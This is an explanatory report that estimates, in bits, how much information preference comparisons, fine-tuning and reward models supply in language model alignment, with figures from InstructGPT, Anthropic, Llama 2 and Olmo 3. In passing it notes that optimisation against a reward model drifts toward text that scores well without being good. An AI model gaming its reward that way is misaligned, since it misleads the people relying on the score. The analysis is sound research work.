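# How much information preference data and fine-tuning supply in language model alignment

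## How a model is trained after pretraining, and what a bit measures

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). All later training is called post-training, in which developers adjust the model with much smaller sets of example answers, human judgements and automatic scores.

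The smaller phase seems to determine how the model behaves. In 2022 OpenAI tuned GPT-3 using answers and rankings from about 40 contractors, producing a series of models called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to that of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) estimates that the tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

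The contractors' judgements are a small amount of data with a large effect, perhaps because they put new behaviour into the model, or perhaps because they only pick out behaviour that was already there among many others. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what each stage of training feeds into the model, and we need a unit for comparing the amounts.

### The stages, with an item from each

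Pretraining data is ordinary text, such as a sentence that begins "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives probabilities for the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text, because nothing in the training signal marks where an answer should stop. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of prompting the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with these same words. The model produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

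The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is blurry. After the main pretraining run for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues train the model on a further 100 billion tokens, a stage they call midtraining. They deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so the base version has already been trained on assistant-like text before fine-tuning starts.

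Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but the text is a prompt together with a good response, which the model learns to reproduce. One of the illustrative prompts for InstructGPT is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The training item is that request plus a story written by a contractor. Lambert credits this stage with teaching the question-and-answer format. Tülu 3 405B, which went through supervised fine-tuning and the stages after it, responds to the prompt about 2006 by naming Bush, giving the dates of his two terms, and stopping.

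Developers next collect comparisons, because it is easier to see which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them they will be fine and should stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. A labeler marks the reply they prefer, and the resulting data item consists of the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected one. The chosen reply is only judged better than the rejected one, and Lambert points out that both can be wrong. Labelers often give more than a plain choice. In Anthropic's early work, they used an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a two-way signal for training. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the developers split these rankings into pairs.

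A reward model turns these choices into a score. It is a language model whose output developers have replaced with a single number, r, for a given prompt and response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, through the logistic function:

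P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the labeler picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, and if A leads by two points, 88%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the labeler picks A. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the labelers' actual choices.

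Then the developers optimise the language model against the reward model. An item at this stage is a bare prompt. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If nothing held it back, this process would drift towards text that scores well without being good, since the score is only a stand-in for what people want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lambert writes the objective as

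average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets how much the movement costs. People call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route to the same objective. It trains on the pairs themselves, making the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model.

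The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the model of human taste with a check that a program can run. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a scored task that has the same form as the items used in this training. The task asks how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and "five" earns 1 while any other answer earns 0. A program can also check an instruction such as one that Lambert quotes, to write a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, but it checks only the first letters of the sentences, not the rest of the poem.

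Developers do not all run the stages in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows open models through post-training. Among them, OLMo 2 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning.

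The information these stages supply can't be compared by counting tokens, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training text, possibly a lot of it, and only the prompt and the score come from outside.

### Bits, entropy and next-token loss

A bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Less probable outcomes give more information. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with one chance in four gives two bits and an event with one chance in 1,024 gives ten.

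Now load the coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time. Heads gives only 0.15 bits to someone who knows about the loading, because they expected it. Tails gives 3.32 bits but turns up one time in ten. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. This average is the entropy of the toss. For any yes/no outcome with probability p it is

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

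which reaches its highest value, one bit, at p = 1/2 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The importance of the question makes no difference. Whether a coin toss settles who washes up or who goes to prison, its result has at most one bit of entropy.

The loss that pretraining reduces is the same quantity. At each position, it is the logarithm of one over the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "George" a probability of 1/4 after the words about 2006, its loss there is two bits. If it then gives "Bush" 99% after "George W.", the loss at that point is about 0.01 bits. (Software generally uses natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits.) Added up over a document, the loss is very nearly the number of bits that someone with the model would need to store the document exactly, using the model's predictions to compress it.

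The reward model's loss works the same way. If the model scores one reply two points above the other, the loss is 0.18 bits when the labeler agrees and 3.07 bits when the labeler disagrees. The drift penalty is also in bits if it is computed with base-2 logarithms. It is the average number of extra bits needed to store the tuned model's responses using the starting model's predictions instead of the tuned model's own.

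The number of bits in a text therefore depends on the model receiving it. A document that carries thousands of bits for a poor model may carry a few hundred for a good one. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it sees the data. The better the prior already fits, the less information the data can add. In post-training, the prior is the base model, which Lambert calls a "strong prior".

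Most of the bits in a message may be irrelevant to what we want to learn, so we also need mutual information, the average number of bits that observing one thing gives about another. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the listener has one bit of uncertainty about the coin. Afterwards, there is a 90% chance that the report is right, which leaves h(0.9), or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty. The report itself contains one bit, but only 0.53 bits are about the coin, and the rest is noise. The same report would give no information about the coin to a listener who already knew how it had landed.

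### Value information and the three claims

The bits that matter most here are value information, meaning those that determine which conduct or outcomes a model favours, as distinct from what it knows or can do. The fact that Bush was president in 2006 is knowledge, and being able to write both the blunt and the warm reply to the panicking speaker is an ability. Value information determines which reply the model gives when nobody has asked for either manner.

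Lambert and colleagues note that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but refers to moral or ethical principles in ordinary speech. In this report, value information covers what a model favours, whether or not anyone should approve of it. Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure as aligning GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

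A base model's knowledge includes knowledge about values. One trained on novels can continue the speech of a kind nurse or a cruel landlord. It has a good deal of information about how each would treat the panicking speaker, but that information does not make it favour either.

Real training items mix the categories. Most of the bits in the bear story specify its wording, and only a few concern whether the model should do as the user asks. A comparison can consist almost entirely of value information, as with the two replies above, or contain hardly any, as when the chosen answer is a correct sum and the rejected one is a wrong sum. The number of bits in a dataset is therefore an upper limit on the value information in it, and the true amount may be far lower.

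With these terms the explanation that many researchers find natural comes apart into three claims:

1. A single comparison carries at most about one bit, because a choice between two responses is a yes/no outcome.
2. The preference datasets that developers use are small, in bits, next to what pretraining supplies.
3. Tuning mostly selects among behaviours that the base model could already produce, and teaches little that is new.

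OpenAI combined the last two in an early form in 2022, when it wrote that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had and gave the small share of compute and data as its reason. The closely related superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.

If all three hold, the puzzle has a simple answer. A small number of judgements could completely determine a model's conduct, as long as pretraining had already supplied the candidates. In the game of twenty questions, twenty yes/no answers can single out one item from about a million if both players already know the items. Describing an item from scratch takes far more information, since a 100-token reply at two bits per token takes 200 bits.

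But the claim about selection does not follow from the other two. Comparisons are only one of the inputs to post-training, and a written demonstration can carry many more bits than a choice between two replies. Checkable tasks raise a different difficulty, since the score carries very little information but filters the model's own attempts, which can be any length. Lambert accepts much of the selection view for light tuning but rejects it for the heavy training recipes used on recent models. His main example is that base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning alone can learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This example concerns ability and leaves open whether the same training also changes what a model favours, which could depend on far fewer bits.

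## How many bits one comparison can carry

The claim that one comparison carries at most about one bit has a very short proof. Let V stand for whatever the developer wants the model to learn from labelers, which could be as narrow as whether they like the warm reply or as broad as a score for every possible reply to every possible prompt. Let Q be the question the labeler sees, meaning the prompt and the two replies, and let L be the label, A or B. The information that the label gives about V is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, minus the uncertainty about it that would remain for someone who already knew V:

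I(V; L | Q) = H(L | Q) − H(L | Q, V) ≤ H(L | Q) ≤ 1

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy, and the bar means "given". Entropy is never negative, so subtracting H(L | Q, V) cannot raise the total, and a yes/no outcome has at most one bit of entropy.

The proof holds for any V. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures the average drop in uncertainty about V once the label is known. If V is one of a trillion possible characters for the model, identifying it takes about 40 bits, and one label still supplies at most one of them on average. By the same argument, n labels supply at most n bits, and they supply less when earlier labels make later ones predictable.

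### Rankings and noisy labels

A labeler who ranks k replies picks one of k! possible orders (k! is k × (k−1) × … × 1), so the maximum rises to log₂ k! bits. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which allows up to 4.6 bits for a ranking of four and 18.5 bits for a ranking of nine. Developers can split a ranking of nine into 36 pairs, but counting one bit per pair gives about twice the true maximum, because many of the pairs follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, the pair of A and C adds no information.

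A rating on an eight-point scale, like the one in Anthropic's early work, can carry up to three bits. Reducing it to a two-way signal loses some of that information.

Labelers also make mistakes. Suppose that one of the two replies is better by the developer's standard, and that the labeler picks it with probability a, whichever reply it is. Someone who knew the right answer would still have h(a) bits of uncertainty about the label. The proof subtracts this uncertainty, so the label carries at most 1 − h(a) bits about the right answer. A labeler who is right 90% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits, and one who guesses at random supplies none.

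Developers can't observe a directly, because nobody has the right answers. They can observe how often two labelers agree on the same pair. If the two are equally accurate and err independently, they agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². Suppose they agree 73% of the time. Then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

2a² − 2a + 0.27 = 0

a = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84

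and 1 − h(0.84) is about 0.36 bits. (The equation has another solution, a ≈ 0.16, which describes labelers who are usually wrong.)

The figure of 0.36 depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that labelers are equally accurate on every pair. Suppose instead that labelers always get 46% of the pairs right and guess at random on the other 54%. They would still agree 73% of the time. A learner that could tell the two kinds of pairs apart would get an average of 0.46 bits per label. A learner that couldn't would get only 0.16 bits, because it would have to treat every label as 73% likely to be right. So the same agreement rate can correspond to yields that differ by a factor of almost three.

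Another assumption is that labelers make errors independently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If two labelers share that habit, they will agree on many pairs that they both judged wrongly, and the calculation will overstate their accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that each comparison has a right answer. The same textbook notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) models each annotator as having a private, unobserved reward function. Reward learning then fits one set of scores to the pooled probabilities. On this view, a label that is wrong about the group's preference may accurately report the annotator's own. It could carry up to one bit about that annotator's preferences, but pooled training treats it as noise.

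Finally, not all of the remaining fraction of a bit is information about values. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists helpfulness and honesty among the things a reward model compresses into a single number, along with tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Preferences about format, such as a taste for bullet points, take up the same limited capacity as preferences about values, such as a dislike of flattery.

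### Can one label remove ten bits of uncertainty?

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call it a common confusion to believe that a binary label can provide at most one bit. They consider a learner that is choosing among m possible rules and sees an example that only one of them fits. The example makes the learner certain of the rule, which removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, however few values the label could take. They think this helps explain why a handful of fine-tuning examples can bring out an ability that a model already has.

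To test this, take 1,024 equally likely rules and a question to which exactly one of them predicts the answer "yes".

| Answer | Chance | Rules left | Bits gained | Chance × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| No | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Average | | | | 0.011 |

Asking whether one particular rule out of 1,024 is the right one yields about a hundredth of a bit on average. A "yes" does remove ten bits of uncertainty, as Donoway and colleagues claim, but the answer is almost always "no", which eliminates only one rule. Ten questions that each split the remaining rules evenly would always identify the right one, while asking about the rules one at a time would take around 500 questions on average.

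The ceiling therefore applies to the average, though a single lucky outcome can exceed it. Donoway and colleagues go further and write that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be as large as log m even if the label has little entropy. Mutual information is an average, so the proof above rules this out. Elsewhere they correctly state that entropy and mutual information are expectations, and that the most generalizable information a model can extract from a training set is the total that the set contains.

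The formal version of their claim, Proposition 5.2, is much narrower than it looks. It requires that exactly one rule predicts the label the learner sees, and that the m rules divide evenly among the k possible labels, so that m/k rules predict each one. Together these conditions imply m/k = 1, so there must be exactly as many labels as rules. For a yes/no label, the proposition therefore covers only the case of two rules, where log₂ m is one bit and does not conflict with the ceiling. The case of 1,024 rules fails the requirement of even division. The proposition adds that, without even division, an example contributes at most the smaller of log k and log m. That is true on average but not for each outcome, since the rare "yes" in the 1,024-rule case takes ten bits to encode and log₂ k is one.

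A dataset of n labels is very unlikely to supply many more than n bits in total, even though a lucky label can supply more than one. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n labels, and a sequence supplies at least n + s bits only if its probability was at most 2^−(n+s). All such sequences together therefore have a probability of at most 2^−s. The chance that 10,000 labels supply 10,020 bits or more is below one in a million.

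These probabilities are the learner's own, and they could be wrong. If a developer already knows which of the 1,024 rules is right and asks the labeler about that one, the answer is certain to be "yes", and a model that gave "yes" one chance in 1,024 takes in ten bits. That information came from the developer's choice of question. A learner that understood how the developer picks questions could have identified the rule from the question before any label arrived. The total information is I(V; Q) + I(V; L | Q), and the one-bit ceiling applies only to the second term, which comes from the label.

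The objection is also stronger when the "label" is a piece of text. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses, depending on what the asker wants. A single written example can settle which kind of response to give. With 1,024 possible responses, each fitting a different rule, one example would always supply ten bits.

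A label that carries only one bit of information can still have a large effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to adopt a formal or a casual manner, and one label settles which it uses. The label supplies one bit, but it removes one bit of uncertainty about the model's manner on every later prompt.

### What it costs to pick out a behaviour

The formula for surprise also works backwards. If the prior gives a behaviour probability p, then picking that behaviour out costs log₂(1/p) bits.

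Suppose a base model generates many continuations of the earlier conversation with the user who is panicking about a presentation. In one out of four, it acknowledges the stress before advising anything. Of those, one in eight offers a single concrete step instead of a list, and of those, one in 32 stops there without drifting into unrelated text. The developer wants all three behaviours, which occur together with probability 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/32, or 1 in 1,024. Selecting for them takes 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 bits, or at least 28 labels at 0.36 bits per label. The number of bits rises slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer, so one continuation in a million would take about 20 bits and one in a billion about 30. A behaviour to which the prior gives zero probability would take infinitely many bits, so no number of labels can select it.

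The drift penalty used in preference training, the KL divergence from the starting model, gives the same number. If tuning makes the model always reply in the desired way without changing the relative probabilities of those replies, the divergence is log₂(1/p), or 10 bits per reply. If the model replies in the desired way only 90% of the time, the divergence falls to about 8.5 bits.

Ten bits is a minimum, and ordinary comparisons could require far more than ten labels. A developer could sample 1,024 replies, of which one on average will be the desired kind, and run a knockout tournament to find the best. That takes 1,023 comparisons, most of them between replies that nobody wants. Ten labels would be enough only if labelers made no errors and each question split the remaining candidates in half, for example by setting two replies side by side that differ only in whether they acknowledge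 the stress. So needing thousands of labels doesn't show that the behaviour took thousands of bits to specify.

The total number of bits needed also depends on how the prior links one prompt to another. If the base model's possible behaviours are something like a set of consistent characters, then the ten bits that pick out the warm and practical one for this user pick it out for every other user too. If the prior were instead independent across prompts, the developer would need ten bits for each, or 10,000 bits for 1,000 prompts. The claim that tuning selects among existing behaviours seems to me to depend mainly on which kind of prior the base model has, and arithmetic about labels can't settle that.

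### Labels and the text around them

A comparison includes a lot of text, but the human supplies only the label. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each new token for most of pretraining. At that rate, a 200-token reply written by a person carries about 600 bits, as much as 1,650 labels at 0.36 bits each. Most of the 600 bits specify wording, as in the bear story, but a written reply can still carry far more information than a label, and it can show a model something the model would hardly ever have produced by itself.

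Given the prompt, the model's parameters and a random number generator completely determine the replies sampled from it, and neither contains anything new about what the labeler wants. Even if the replies are thousands of tokens long, the only new human information is the choice between them. Replies from other sources can add information. If a person writes or edits one, their work adds information about what they want, and if a stronger model writes them, they carry information from that model's training. The prompt may also be informative when a real user wrote it.

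The reward model adds nothing to the labelers' information either, however many replies it goes on to score. The reason is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that C depends on V only through B, as when B is the set of labels and C is something a computer works out from them. The information that B and C together give about V breaks down in two ways:

I(V; B, C) = I(V; B) + I(V; C | B) = I(V; C) + I(V; B | C)

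Once B is known, C gives no further information about V, so I(V; C | B) is zero. Since I(V; B | C) also can't be negative, I(V; C) ≤ I(V; B). This means that processing data never adds information about V and may lose some.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a chain that encodes human preferences in the reward model and then decodes them into the tuned language model. If a developer collects 50,000 labels and then has the reward model score ten million replies, the scores contain at most 50,000 bits from the labelers.

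The scores can still be better than the labels alone would allow, because the reward model starts out as a pretrained language model. Qiu and colleagues model it as a network of possible replies, some linked by comparisons and many others by similarities learned in pretraining. A judgement about one pair can therefore affect the scores of replies that no labeler has seen. The inequality still applies to the information that the labels add to what pretraining supplied. A reward model that scores an unfamiliar reply sensibly may be using a good deal of information about human preferences from the pretraining text.

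### What no number of comparisons can settle

Some questions about V can't be answered with any number of labels, even though more labels have always meant more bits in the cases so far. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function that turns the true reward function into something a learner can observe. If two reward functions produce the same observations, even infinite data can't tell them apart, so the learner can only narrow the true reward function down to a group. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same decision in the developer's intended use.

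The arbitrary zero point of the scores is harmless, because moving it doesn't change which reply the model should give. The lack of information about strength of preference is more of a problem. Suppose three replies have true scores of 0, 1 and 10, or of 0, 1 and 1.2. A perfectly consistent labeler gives the same labels in both cases, because the order is the same. But preference training maximizes average reward, and the best behavior can depend on the size of the gaps. Suppose the model must either always give the middle reply, which scores 1, or give the best and worst replies equally often. The second option averages 5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so it is better in the first case and worse in the second.

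*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that standard labels mainly give the order of the replies, and that information about the strength of preference comes in indirectly, partly through the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, a pair that splits labelers 55 to 45 has a smaller score gap than one that splits them 95 to 5. So when labelers disagree, their labels carry fewer bits about which reply is better, but if the disagreement follows the Bradley-Terry formula, it can show how much better that reply is.

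Skalse and colleagues also prove that if two reward functions fit a set of comparisons equally well, nothing computed from those comparisons alone can determine which is correct. The result resembles the data-processing inequality but doesn't involve probabilities. If a reward model ends up with one of the two functions, that choice comes from its prior or training procedure, not from the labelers.

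The Bradley-Terry formula can also lose information that the labels contain. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) observe that comparison data encode, for each prompt and pair of replies, the probability that one reply beats the other. If some set of scores reproduces those probabilities, training with enough data recovers them. If none does, training converges on the closest match that scores allow, measured by KL divergence, with more frequent pairs weighted more heavily.

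Labelers who are each consistent can together produce data that no scores fit. Suppose one labeler ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The closest set of scores makes all three replies equal and predicts an even split on every pair, so the reward model retains none of the labelers' preferences.

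Pukdee and colleagues tested the general prediction with artificial data whose true probabilities they knew. With data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. They then altered the data so that no scores could fit them exactly. The error started at 10.2 points and was still 6.6 with the largest dataset. The learned scores converged on the same target in both cases, so more labels wouldn't remove most of the remaining error.

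### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Within these limits, developers can get much more from each label by picking the right pairs, as the formula for the ceiling shows. Suppose a learner is choosing between two equally plausible reward models. If both predict that A wins 90% of the time, the label doesn't help the learner choose. If both predict an even split, the label has a full bit of entropy but still doesn't help. If one gives A a 90% chance and the other gives A 10%, their average prediction is an even split, and the label supplies 1 − h(0.9), or 0.53 bits. A useful pair is therefore one where the remaining candidates disagree and each is confident.

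Theoretical work supports the part about confidence. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reward a system loses by acting on estimated scores instead of true ones. With no assumption about how clear the labelers' preferences are, halving the bound requires cutting the squared error in the scores by a factor of eight. In the limit where the best reply always wins by a clear margin, halving the squared error is enough.

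Besides having clear margins, the pairs have to cover the differences that matter later. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, so each training set could supply at most 10,000 bits. They tested all the models on held-out comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74% for HH-RLHF, which emphasizes safety, to 82% for UltraFeedback itself. They attribute much of the gap to what they call connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs constrain scores on the test distribution. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because there are only four datasets, another reward model supplied the test labels, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF.

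In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared ways of tuning a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The baseline collected all its comparisons on replies from the starting model, then fitted a reward model and optimized the language model against it. The improved method updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, and used an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which replies to compare. They report that it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the baseline's performance with 200,000.

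The baseline's improvement on this test therefore needed at most 20,000 bits of information from people, or a tenth of a bit for each label the baseline used. The rest of its labels' capacity went to noise, repetition or details that didn't affect the score. The improved method is still limited to one bit per comparison, but it had room to gain because comparisons of randomly sampled replies carry far less than that.

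The gains would probably be smaller with human labelers. The labels in the experiment came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored both responses in each pair and sampled a choice using the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulator applies a single standard and its errors have exactly the form that the learner assumes, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when labelers disagree or share biases. Some of the gain also came from updating the models continuously rather than from the choice of pairs. The thousandfold gain that Asghari and colleagues expect at a million labels is an extrapolation.

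Smaller studies support this. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, found that when labels were limited, random pairing did worse than a tournament that matched replies by approximate information gain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee on how many labels are needed when pairs are chosen carefully, along with an information-theoretic lower bound.

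All these methods need a good estimate of what the reward model doesn't yet know, which is hard to get for a large neural network. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, note that the original method for reinforcement learning from human feedback chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Its inventors found that this made performance worse on some tasks. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin's version estimates uncertainty only for the last layer of the reward model, about 512 parameters, and mixes uncertain pairs with pairs of strong candidates. They report better label efficiency than standard training, but they tested it on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

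## How large real preference and tuning datasets are, in bits

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose between two video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the person gave about 900 bits of feedback, one per choice, in less than an hour.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Hopper began by moving at random. From time to time the system showed a person two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and the person picked the one closer to a backflip. Three reward models learned from these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to get high scores from these models.

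The figure of 900 bits could be too low, because the person could also mark two clips as equally good, and with three possible answers the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per comparison. It could also be too high, because people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so on the clearest pairs the person is right 95% of the time and a choice between two clips carries 1 − h(0.95), or 0.71 bits. That makes about 640 bits for the backflip. On the standard robot tasks, a human label was worth 50% to 100% as much as one from an error-free simulated judge, depending on the task.

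OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It is six lines of code, about 200 characters, so stating the goal in code seems to take a number of bits of the same order as showing it through choices. Learning to perform the backflip took far more information than the 900 bits that specified the goal. The robot practised for the equivalent of about 70 hours, and everything it learned about how its body moves and falls came from the simulator. For a language model, the pretraining text supplies much of the information that the simulator supplied here.

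### Comparisons made by people

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) needed 60,000 labels for summarizing text and 5,000 for simpler tasks that involved only style.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Splitting these into pairs gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but the rankings contain at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits because pairs from the same ranking are partly redundant. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to treat each ranking as one item. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not produced any of the data or taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

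*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's early dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, and in others they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The dataset had about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm. At one point roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80% of the data, so most of the information was about those workers' preferences.

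Anthropic's researchers compared their own judgements with the crowdworkers' on about 320 of these comparisons and agreed about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75% of the time and a label carried 0.20 bits. This estimate may be too low, because Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

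Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators chose between two replies and rated the strength of their preference on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". That makes eight possible answers, or up to three bits per comparison. In training, Meta required a larger score gap between the replies when the preference was stronger.

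Some labels are much more predictable than others. Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted 81% of new choices that annotators rated "significantly better", but only 55% of those in the weakest category. By the formula 1 − h(a), the model could predict about 0.29 bits per label in the strongest category and less than 0.01 bits in the weakest.

### Comparisons made by machines

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) combined 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness with 182,831 comparisons on harm, which a language model made by applying written principles. Many developers now use machine labels for most or all of their preference data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, says that even a smaller contract for human labels costs around $500,000. He also says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between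 human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown.

Olmo 3's preference stage used 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Of these, 125,000 came from delta learning, a heuristic that pairs a more capable reply with a less capable one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing models from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives a total of 150,000 pairs for a procedure that follows Olmo 3's, so the total may depend on the version of the procedure.

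Ettinger and colleagues designed this stage to improve the model's abilities beyond what supervised fine-tuning could do, and contrast it with earlier work that used preference tuning mainly to match human values. The one-bit ceiling is also a poor guide to how much information such pairs supply. Someone who knows that the more capable model's reply always wins, and which model wrote each reply, learns nothing from the label. Any new information is in the replies, which outside models wrote.

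In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered the largest collection, 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and trained reward models on 26 million of them. People took part only in the first stage, which collected roughly a million pairs. The team used the human labels to test the reward model and as examples for the language models that labelled the training pairs.

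The much larger second stage involved no people. Where the first-stage reward model confidently agreed with an existing label, Liu and colleagues kept the label without further checks. Such labels add little to what the model had already learned, since a label it predicts with 95% probability supplies 0.07 bits. All the human-labelled pairs went into the first stage, so by the data-processing inequality the 26 million labels contain at most about a million bits from human choices, plus any information from the guidelines the annotators wrote.

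| Dataset | Comparisons | Who labelled them | Agreement | Maximum bits | Bits after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot backflip, Christiano and colleagues | 900 | The researchers | 10% random answers (assumed) | 900 | 640 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 rankings of 4–9 replies | About 40 contractors | 73% | 150,000–610,000 | 54,000–220,000 |
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | 162,000 | Crowdworkers | 63% | 162,000 | 32,000 |
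| Meta's own data, *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Hired annotators | 63–73% (borrowed) | 1.4 million | 280,000–510,000 |
| Anthropic, *Constitutional AI* | 318,127 | People (43%), a language model (57%) | 63% for people (borrowed) | 318,000 | 27,000 for people's labels |
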